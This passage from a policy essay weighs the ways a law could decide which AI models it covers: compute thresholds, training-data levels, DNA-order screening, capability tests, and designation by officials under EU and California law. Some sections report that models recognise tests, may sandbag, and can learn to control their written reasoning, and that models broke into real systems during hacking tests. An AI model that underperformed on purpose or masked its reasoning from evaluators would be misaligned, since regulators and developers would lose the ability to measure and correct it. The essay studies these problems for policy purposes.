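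A threshold of 10²³ would do better, but probably not by much, because few biological models are known to exceed it. Even if five of the 57 tools did and all five were Red, which is about as favourable to the threshold as the evidence allows, it would still miss eight of the 13 Red tools. In the earlier invented example, a biological threshold of 10²³ caught every hazardous biological model, but the real one would probably have missed most of the real hazardous models.

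### Do the tools matter without laboratory skill?

Some experts think current tools add little danger. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, found that biological models have limited ability to predict pathogenesis (how an infection causes disease). Making what a model designs, and getting it to work, also takes practical skills that scientists learn at the bench and rarely write down in full. Steph Guerra of RAND, quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), said that capabilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

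If that is right, a given biological model is unlikely to be hazardous, and the burden of heavy duties on small laboratories would outweigh the benefit.

However, the need for skill does not stop people who already have it. GovAI is concerned that some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, which matters most if a state or a trained team uses them.

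General-purpose AI may also give non-experts some of the skill they lack. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that it already makes biological weapons more likely. Harvard's Belfer Center considers this lowering of barriers the most immediate misuse risk, citing language models together with open-source biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agents that plan, use outside software and carry out complex workflows by themselves. Someone with such an agent may not need to know how to run a specialised tool.

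The objection is a good reason to keep duties light for now, but a weaker reason to exempt small tools entirely, because nobody can recall a tool once its developer has published the weights, and the agents that can use it keep improving. The objection also suggests that a compute threshold has some use here, because the agent is likely to be a large general-purpose model above the threshold, even if the biological tool it runs is far below it.

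### A lower threshold for biology

The simplest fix is to restore the biological threshold and lower it. It would still be a rule, except for the word "primarily", which a legislature could replace with a percentage or a number of tokens.

As the threshold falls, the cost of testing a model rises relative to the cost of training it. At the earlier price of $1.50 an hour for an A100, a training run of 10²³ operations costs about $330,000 and one of 10²² about $33,000. The $0.5 million test from the earlier example would cost more than the larger run and 15 times as much as the smaller one. University groups train most of these models and give many of them away, so they would have little income to pay for the test.

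If the law dropped the size requirement and required testing for all 1,131 tools in the index, and only the 13 rated Red were hazardous, the false alarms would cost $559 million, or $43 million per hazardous tool found. That might be worth paying to prevent an epidemic, especially if the government paid. If each tool faced $10 million of duties, the figure would be $860 million per hazardous tool. Some of the tools that nobody scored may also be hazardous, which would lower both figures. Testing only the 57 advanced tools would cost $28.5 million in all, but choosing those tools requires judgement, so the trigger would be closer to a standard.

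A lower threshold would also work badly for fine-tuned models. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey, 253 were fine-tuned, 58 of them from a single family, ESM-2. If the law counted only the new compute, nearly all the fine-tuned models would fall below the threshold. If it also counted the original training, it would cover every fine-tuned version of a large model, whether for designing detergents or studying influenza.

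### A trigger based on dangerous data

A law could instead base its trigger on the data used to train a model. Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 contains the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the highest level covers laboratory results about changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. At the lower restricted levels, users would need to register or prove their identity. At the upper levels, they would have to work inside a secure computing facility, and they could not remove the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

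The proposal controls access to data, but a legislature could use the same levels as a trigger for models, covering any model trained on data at or above a chosen level. As with a compute threshold, developers would know before training whether a model would be covered. A trigger at level 1 would cover the version of Evo 2 fine-tuned on human viruses but not the original. A trigger at level 3 would cover neither, because viral sequences alone count only as level 1.

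As written, the levels are a standard, because each covers data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn certain things. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American research policy for using the same phrase, because it means scientists must apply a vague test to their own experiments. They propose an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would turn the levels into rules by listing the families of virus, the properties measured and the quantities of data. Kaplow recommends something similar when many people face the same question.

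The amount of viral data a trigger requires affects how many models it covers. About 2 per cent of the entries in UniProtKB, a standard protein database, are viral, so a trigger at level 1 with no minimum amount could cover almost any model trained on the whole database. A narrower trigger would affect far fewer people. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38 (under 4 per cent) used GISAID, which holds influenza and coronavirus sequences, although other models get viral data from elsewhere.

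Old data is the biggest gap, because Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data and a great deal is already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that anyone can take an open model whose developer left viruses out of the training data and fine-tune it on viral data still on the web. A trigger for models would apply to that person too, but officials might never find out about the fine-tuning. Some models also predict how well viruses survive and spread from sequences alone, without the laboratory results that the upper levels protect. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will be wrong and the board will have to redraw them.

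Scientists studying infectious disease would bear most of the burden, while developers who never use pathogen data would have to do almost nothing. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues would guarantee deadlines and appeals, have Congress pay for a secure computing platform, and lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

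### Checking DNA orders

A third option is to screen what people try to make rather than regulate the model. Laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Trump and colleagues call this a good place to start because it is already near a physical choke point. Screening works the same way whether a design came from a huge model, a tiny one or a textbook, and it also covers designs from models released years ago.

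Checking an ordered sequence against a list applies a rule, but deciding whether an unlisted sequence would do something harmful, or whether a customer has a good reason to want it, requires a standard.

CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* warns that biological design tools could produce a harmful sequence that doesn't match a prohibited one. Screening also misses chemical weapons, which need no DNA, and orders to any company that doesn't screen. It burdens manufacturers and their customers, while the developer of the model would have no new duties. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might wait longer for an order that raises a false alarm.

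Screening therefore can't fully replace a trigger for models, because it doesn't make anyone test a model or protect its weights. Better design tools will also make screeners' work harder. Trump and colleagues describe research in which AI protein-design tools strained screening software, but the software could be strengthened when its operators had early warning and a way to test it. To get that warning regularly, screeners would need access to new design tools before release. Only 3.8 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's survey offered online access that lets the developer control who uses them. A law requiring early access would need a way to decide which developers had to provide it.

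## Can a capability evaluation serve as the trigger?

Size and training data are indirect evidence of danger. A capability trigger would cover a model if tests show that it can do something hazardous. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes training compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are a proxy for risk. Testing a model removes the need to use compute as a proxy, so in principle the law could cover a tiny but dangerous protein model and exempt a huge chatbot that isn't dangerous.

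### From a dangerous ability to a cut-off

The designer of the trigger first names an ability, such as helping someone with a biology degree to make a known pathogen. Having testers make the pathogen would be too dangerous, so they need a substitute. It might be a set of questions about laboratory problems, or a trial in which volunteers attempt similar but harmless work, half of them with the model's help. Testers then try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation, and compare the result with a cut-off.

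Elicitation matters because a determined criminal will get more out of a model than a tester who asks once. If a model succeeds on a share p of attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 100. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the law would exempt the model if testers allowed 10 attempts and cover it if they allowed 100. Allowing 100 attempts is realistic only if the user can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in worked, but a biologist may need weeks to find out whether a change to a virus had any effect.

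Testers also have to decide which version of the model to test. President Biden's executive order included, alongside its compute thresholds, a broad definition covering models that performed well at seriously risky tasks "or could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance, even if the developer had added safeguards. The clause about modification matters because a test of the original Evo 2 would have missed what the model learned when researchers fine-tuned it on human viruses.

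A model's capabilities also depend on the software around it. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) of the think tank Third Way notes that agents such as OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw are systems built around models, and that laws about models won't cover them. A tester who gives a small model no tools may therefore underestimate what it can do inside such a system.

### A fixed score or an expert's judgement

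A capability trigger is a rule if the law names the test and the threshold score. It is a standard if the law leaves experts to judge which models have "high-impact capabilities", as the EU's AI Act does. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that specific criteria are better suited to regulations, which agencies can update, and that general descriptions are more typical of statutes.

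If the trigger is a fixed score on a named test, developers know which scores would bring a model under regulation. A developer who wants to avoid regulation could train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the underlying ability. The trigger could also apply to a harmless model, which may score well from memory if the test questions leak into its training data.

The test will also need replacing as models improve, and a new test doesn't measure quite the same thing. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, updated the tasks in its best-known benchmark, it acknowledged that the new tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, but considered the improvement worth it (METR, 2026). Such a change is tolerable in research, but in a statute it could bring some models under the law and exempt others without anyone having voted to change the threshold.

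A standard works better here because experts can ignore a leaked question or an odd score. But two groups of competent experts can disagree about the same model, and the developer can't know in advance which group will decide. A capability standard also doesn't automatically cover small models. The broad definition in the Biden order applied only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so it would have excluded a model with one billion, however dangerous.

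The cut-off can be absolute or relative. The Center for Data Innovation praises the AI Act for defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models instead of by a fixed figure. A relative cut-off rises with the frontier, which keeps the number of covered models small. But it would exempt a small model that could do what the best model did two years earlier. If that ability was dangerous and nobody has built a defence against it, it is still dangerous, and more people now have access to it. An absolute cut-off would keep covering such models, but would eventually cover a great many of them.

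### Who has to run the test?

Under a capability trigger, a developer can't know whether the law applies until somebody has tested the model. Testing is expensive, so a duty to test is itself a burden. The law must therefore specify who has to test, which requires a second trigger. If that trigger also depended on capabilities, somebody would have to test the model before anyone knew whether testing was required.

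A legislature could avoid the circle of having to test a model to learn whether it must be tested by making every developer test every model, but that gets expensive quickly. It could have officials do the testing, but they can test only models they know about and can access. It could use a feature that is cheaper to measure, such as compute, to decide who must test. Or it could forbid anyone to release an untested hazardous model and leave developers to judge whether they need a test.

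Leaving it to developers gives them a reason not to look. Suppose 1 per cent of models of some kind are hazardous, a test costs $0.5 million and the full duties cost $10 million. A developer that tests expects to spend

0.5 + (0.01 × 10) = $0.6 million

Suppose also that officials eventually discover one in ten untested hazardous models. A developer that skips the test then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught with a hazardous model. Testing would be cheaper only if the penalty were more than $600 million, which a company worth $5 million couldn't pay. A conscientious developer might test anyway, but it would then be at a disadvantage against one that didn't.

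The wording can make this worse. If a law covers only models that evaluation has shown to be dangerous, it doesn't apply to a developer that never evaluates its model. A law that covers all dangerous models, evaluated or not, could apply to that developer, but the developer could break it without knowing.

A capability trigger also comes too late to influence the decision to train, but this matters less for small models. Someone who spends $33,000 training a small model and then learns that the law forbids its release loses only that sum. A company that has spent a billion dollars has much more to lose, and much more reason to dispute the evaluation result.

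### What it would cost to test every small model

The total cost of testing depends mostly on the number of models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. At the hypothetical price of $0.5 million a test, testing them all would cost about $52 million to $153 million over several years, which large companies and governments could afford.

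Testing ten thousand small models at the same price would cost $5 billion. If one in a thousand were hazardous, the tests would find ten, at a cost of $500 million for each one found. Ten thousand may also be far too low an estimate, because the law might treat every published fine-tuned variant as a new model. Testing a million variants would cost an absurd $500 billion.

A cheap automated screen would reduce the cost by limiting the full test to the models it flags. Suppose the screen costs $5,000 per model, flags eight of the ten hazardous models, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

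| Approach for 10,000 models, 10 of them hazardous | Full tests | Total cost | Hazardous models found | Cost per hazardous model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every model | 10,000 | $5 billion | 10 | $500 million |
| Screen, then full test if flagged | about 508 | about $304 million | 8 | about $38 million |

The screen cuts the total by more than 90% but misses two hazardous models. The calculation also assumes that a useful $5,000 screen exists. One probably could exist for chatbots, since software can put thousands of questions to a chatbot and grade the answers. It is much less clear what the questions would be for a model that outputs protein sequences.

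These figures leave out the one-time cost of building the test. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so people have to do each task before a model's score can be interpreted. If three people paid $100 an hour each attempted 100 tasks, the labor would cost $240,000 for eight-hour tasks and $810,000 for 27-hour tasks. Spread over ten thousand models, that is $24 or $81 per model. A government could therefore help small developers a good deal by building tests and giving them away.

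A regulator might not want to give away all of its tests, because testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests built by an evaluation partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they were running without the safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth, and later widened the search to roughly 481 million. Few small developers could search on that scale. A law that made thousands of them run hacking tests would probably cause some accidents, which is an argument for sending models to a few approved testers.

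### How reliable are the results?

The main problem with a numerical cut-off is that many scores are too imprecise to show which side a model is on. METR's benchmark estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) found that most of its original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, so the test was saturated, meaning it could no longer measure the best models well.

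*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a best estimate of about 12 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a statute had covered every model with a time horizon above 24 hours, a regulator couldn't have said with any confidence whether it covered this one. A threshold of 4 hours or 100 hours would have been easy to apply, because both fall outside the interval.

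The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the same benchmark fails to separate GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, although the second is obviously more capable. This slightly overstates the problem, because two models' intervals can overlap while the difference between the models is still clear, particularly if both attempted the same tasks. But a legal trigger compares one model with a fixed threshold, so the full width of that model's interval matters.

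METR has since added longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, so a test that is just hard enough in November 2026 would need tasks of about 270 hours by November 2027. A trigger doesn't have to keep up with the best models, though. If experts decide that a certain level of hacking ability is dangerous, the test only needs to be accurate around that level, even if better models get full marks. Saturation is therefore a smaller problem for catching small models than for ranking large ones.

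A precise score can still be a poor guide to real ability. In another METR study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic checks in a popular coding benchmark. A trigger based on that benchmark would overestimate practical ability and cause false alarms.

Tests work best where a computer can check the answer, and dangerous work often can't be checked that way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of its November report, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Breaking into a computer is relatively easy to check. Developing a new pathogen involves many decisions that nobody can grade quickly,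 so a regulator should expect to measure a model's ability to do it less accurately.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. One example is sandbagging, where the model underperforms on purpose. There is good evidence that models can recognise tests, but much less evidence about how often they sandbag.

One study in METR's *Notes* used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. The summary doesn't report that any model lowered its score as a result. A model would have a reason to do so only if it cared what happened after the test, for example because a high score would lead to restrictions,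 as it would under a legal trigger.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often evaluation awareness influenced the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how the company got the figures. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during automated behaviour audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly says in which direction the choices changed, or by how much. The audits also measured conduct, so the 43 per cent is not a rate of sandbagging on capability tests.

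Testers can look for sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this works only if the model can't easily control that reasoning. In an experiment from April 2026, also in METR's *Notes*, researchers fine-tuned four models on a small set of examples in which the reasoning followed instructions about its form. After this small amount of training, the models could control their reasoning on different tasks in an average of 8.8 per cent of cases, which is still low but up from 2.9 per cent.

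The concern that a model will deliberately fail an evaluation applies mostly to large general-purpose models. A DNA model, for example, has no concept of a regulator and can't deliberately fail. With small specialised models, the developer is more likely to cheat, and could submit a weakened version or leave out the fine-tuning that makes the model useful.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on capability tests. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment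 with confidence and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.

When the case for a model's safety rests mostly on its limited abilities, underestimating those abilities removes most of the reassurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

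### No agreed test for biological tools

A more basic problem with small biological models is that experts haven't agreed what to test. Most published thresholds describe help to a person, such as guidance that would let a novice make a weapon. Those thresholds suit chatbots, but a protein model gives no guidance, and a novice wouldn't know how to use its output.

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, acknowledges in its safety framework that there is less research on evaluating biological design tools than on other risks. The developers of Evo 2 did test whether it could predict human viruses and produce their proteins, and a regulator could repeat that test with other DNA models. But nobody has established how accurately a model must predict the effects of mutations before it becomes dangerous, and testing the predictions properly could mean making the dangerous virus. Until there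 is an agreed cut-off, a capability trigger for these tools will have to be a standard, much like RAND's expert ratings.

### The thresholds developers set for themselves

Large AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise to test for dangerous abilities and add protections if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks, nine of which contain capability thresholds. The thresholds most often concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can automate AI research.

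The frameworks agree on the general idea and differ in the details. This is how some of them defined a worrying level of biological ability in December 2025:

| Developer | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
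| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Develop a biological weapon |
| Microsoft | An expert, or someone with a scientific education | Develop a new threat (expert) or a known one |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |

Nearly all of these are standards. The help has to be "significant" or "meaningful", and the company decides whether it is. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible and the science is young. The frameworks from xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical benchmarks. Of the nine companies with capability thresholds, only these two have frameworks that, by METR's count, do not commit to drawing out a model's full abilities. Without a good effort to do that, a benchmark score may be far too low, even though it looks objective.

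The result of an evaluation also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. If it used the tools available on the day of the test instead, each new model would seem to add very little, because the previous one would already help nearly as much. A statutory trigger for small models would have to specify the baseline, since many small models do what some larger model could already do.

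Anthropic's experience with its threshold for automated AI research shows what happens when a model approaches such a threshold. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

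This disagreement arose even though the available information was unusually good. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence still had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. If a statute had used this threshold as its trigger, a court might have had to decide the same question with less expertise.

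Anthropic had also changed the threshold, and the one for new biological and chemical weapons, between its February and August reports. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but it would be odd for a law to let a company change the threshold that decides whether the law applies to it.

Existing laws avoid this by using capability thresholds only to help determine what a company must do once it is already covered. California's statute requires large developers to describe how they define and assess these thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached.

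### The argument over a federal definition

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to base the definition of a frontier model on capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models, would write the definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly. The think tank sees no strong technical basis for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which it expects about 30 notable models to exceed by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Sexton also wants a federal definition that can change over time and is ideally based on capabilities, with guidance from CAISI.

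A single expert body could keep its tests secret, replace them when they leak and apply them consistently, probably better than fifty state governments could. Updating the legal definition quickly enough would be harder. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the usual procedure for changing an American regulation takes between several months and several years. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a definition could be badly out of date before it takes effect, unless Congress shortens the procedure or the definition uses an absolute level of danger that doesn't need updating.

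The proposal also doesn't specify which developers would have to test their models. CAISI now works with some developers voluntarily. If the definition contained no compute threshold, a start-up with a small model would have no quick way to know that it was exempt. The think tank wants the category to include relatively few models, so it may not intend to cover many small ones.

Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, disagreed in the 2026 debate over this choice. Achiam criticized bills that define their scope in FLOP, while Shavit defended compute thresholds because they exempt small models.

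The evidence on training efficiency supports Achiam's position. Shavit's point is about who pays for testing. A developer far below a compute threshold pays nothing, whereas under a pure capability trigger it might have to spend $0.5 million on a test to learn that its model is harmless. Shavit is right that a compute threshold is less burdensome for the great majority of small developers. But it also exempts the few small models that are hazardous, and identifying those requires a test or other evidence of what a model can do.

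## What does regulator discretion add, and what does it cost?

A legislature can ask an official to weigh that evidence and decide whether the law should cover a particular model. An official who designates a model in this way applies a standard to a single case. People also use "discretion" for the power to change a compute threshold, which means writing a new rule for every model.

The power to designate individual models and the power to change the threshold suit different problems. Suppose officials learn that one model trained with 2 × 10²³ operations is hazardous. Lowering the European threshold far enough to cover it would also cover many of the 200 or more models that had passed 10²³ by about the end of 2024, whereas a designation would cover only that model. But if a new training method made hundreds of small models hazardous at once, designating each one could take years, and officials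 would do better to change the threshold.

A regulator's power to change a threshold can be broad or narrow. President Biden's executive order let the Commerce Department choose whatever "set of technical conditions" it thought right. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the final version of California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds from 2027, but not the minimum training cost of $100 million. At the chip price assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $3 million. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁴, the cost minimum would still have excluded nearly all small models.

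### The European procedure, step by step

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission both powers. The procedure starts with an automatic presumption that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. The two-week period can start before training ends, because developers plan training runs and allocate compute well in advance, according to *Recital 112* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the act's preamble. The same duty applies to a smaller model that has high-impact capabilities, but its developer would have to test the model to find out whether it has them.

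With its notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company whose inefficient training produced a weak model might argue this. The threshold is therefore a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a model that meets it is covered unless the developer shows that it should not be. The burden is heavy because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and the Commission must reject arguments that the developer hasn't substantiated well enough.

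The Commission can designate a model below the threshold using criteria in an annex to the act. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It can also designate a model that a developer should have reported but didn't.

The developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider only after six months, and only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months. A developer who thinks the original decision was wrong, but has no new reasons to offer, would have to go to court. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that the best models can complete roughly triples in six months, so a model that officials designated for matching the frontier may be well behind it before its developer can ask them to reconsider.

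The European Commission can change the threshold for everyone by delegated act, a regulation it writes under a power in the statute, which the European Parliament or the member governments can veto. The Commission's text of Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and rewrite the designation criteria.

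Rebuttal, which corrects false alarms, will probably work better than designation, which corrects misses. A company that the law covers needlessly has a strong reason to complain. When the law misses a hazardous model, the developer has no reason to report it, and the people the model might harm don't know about it.

### The seven criteria for designation

Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria that the Commission must take into account:

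1. the number of parameters
2. the quality or size of the training data
3. the amount of training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy
4. the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
5. results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and what tools it can use
6. its reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
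7. the number of registered end users

The annex attaches no weights to its seven considerations. A 2023 compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, was much closer to a pure rule. It initially classified models by two numbers, training compute and business users, and let the Commission update the technical details. In the final law, the number of business users became one of the seven considerations.

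A hazardous model that is small and little known would score low on most of this list. Parameters, compute and (mostly) data measure size, and two other criteria measure popularity. Only the fourth and fifth directly concern what the model can do. The Commission could still designate such a model, because it has to consider the criteria, not add them up. But a developer could reasonably conclude from the list that a small model with few users would not be designated.

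The wording of the test is a bigger obstacle. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, designation is for models with capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold". A distilled chatbot that matches a model trained with 10²⁵ operations fits this description well. A model that is mediocre at everything except hacking fits less well, and officials would have to rely on the word "impact" to designate it.

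The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so most specialised biological models fall outside its power. The annex mentions biological sequences, but a model that only predicts proteins is hard to call general-purpose. The Commission can therefore designate some of the small models that a compute threshold misses, but probably not the biological tools that RAND's experts rated most worrying.

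There is no reliable public report that the Commission had designated any model below 10²⁵ operations by early December 2026, and no confirmed copy of the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires it to publish. That duty allows for trade secrets, so the lack of a report or list doesn't quite prove that no designation exists. But a designation that nobody knows about can't guide other developers. The lack of known designations is weak evidence against having the power, because the Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026.

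### What California gave up

California considered letting its Attorney General change the state's trigger but decided against it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis, describes a bill that defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2027, the Attorney General could have replaced that definition by regulation and updated it every year.

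The July bill also covered smaller models than the final law does. A large developer would have had to address its foundation models generally in its safety protocol and explain how, if at all, it excluded those that posed no material catastrophic risk. A small model distilled by a large laboratory would have been covered unless the laboratory gave a reason to exclude it.

By September the bill had changed "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Besides excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power, the amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At least one change strengthened the bill by lowering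 the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

The state lost less with the Attorney General's power than it might seem. The July bill barred the Attorney General from adding poorly resourced developers, or ones significantly behind the frontier, without new legislation. An Attorney General who decided that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk could only send the legislature a report with a proposal. The power might have lowered the threshold for rich laboratories to 10²⁵, but it could not have covered a hazardous model from a university or a start-up. For small models from large companies, the state lost more through the amendment that excluded models below the threshold.

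### Why California's review criteria favour rules

Only the yearly advice of the California Department of Technology remains, and the legislature can ignore it. The department must consult widely and align its advice with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

It must also weigh early determination, simplicity and outside verifiability. These criteria come almost unchanged from the July bill, where they would have guided the Attorney General. Applying them to the three kinds of trigger gives a clear ranking.

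| Trigger | Can a developer tell before training? | Is the answer simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Mostly, from records of chip use |
| Capability evaluation | No | Only if the law fixes a test and a score | Only with access to the model |
| Designation | No | Yes, once officials have decided | Yes, if officials publish a list |

Designation does fairly well on simplicity and verification, because anyone can look up whether a model is on a list. It fails on timing, because a developer can apply a test before training only if the test's content is already fixed, which is how Kaplow defines a rule.

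None of the three criteria is whether the covered models are the dangerous ones. The department must keep the definitions in line with technology and the scientific literature, which gives it some room to make them more accurate. But it must also apply "frontier" to models on the frontier and "large" to well-resourced developers. If it follows these instructions, the department will probably recommend a different number or a second one, and is unlikely to recommend a power to designate small models.

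### Baseline standards and emergency shutdown

In September 2026, after models from large companies had broken into other organisations' systems, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told California's Government Operations Agency to study a "kill switch" for frontier models, independent verifiers working inside large frontier developers, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. None of these stronger options would have required changing the existing trigger, although a state review found that the 10²⁶ threshold had left some incidents out of scope.

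The recommendations that the Governor of California released on 18 November would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Any AI company, whatever its size, would have these duties. This would cover every small model whose developer counts as a company, but testing them all could cost billions. The state could avoid most of that cost by setting a very light baseline for small developers, such as requiring them only to register and describe their training data.

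The shutdown proposal would require companies to develop verified ways of containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The trigger would instead be the emergency, which the announcement doesn't define, so someone would have to judge each case under pressure. A third proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. That trigger depends on what a developer is doing, regardless of the model's size.

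Shutdown proposals have returned after an earlier defeat. Senate Bill 1047 would have required frontier developers to build in a shutdown capability before training. The July 2025 committee amendments to SB 53 would only have required companies to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The November ideas are all recommendations that the legislature would have to enact.

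### Can officials find a small model in time?

The best argument for discretion is that it can cover a hazard nobody foresaw. In the earlier example, a two-part trigger with a low threshold for biological models still missed a small chatbot that was good at hacking. Adding a third threshold for hacking would catch that chatbot but not the next unforeseen hazard. An official with the power to designate individual models could cover the chatbot as soon as someone showed what it could do, without also covering hundreds of harmless models.

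The power also lets a legislature act before it knows which risks to regulate. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, Ziosi (2026) describes a dilemma: regulating too early may lock in policies that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. A legislature can create the power now and let officials use it when evidence arrives.

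But the power prevents harm from a small model only if officials learn that the model exists, recognise the danger and act before it is too late. As a rough formula,

share of hazardous small models stopped = (share found) × (share of those recognised) × (share of those stopped in time)

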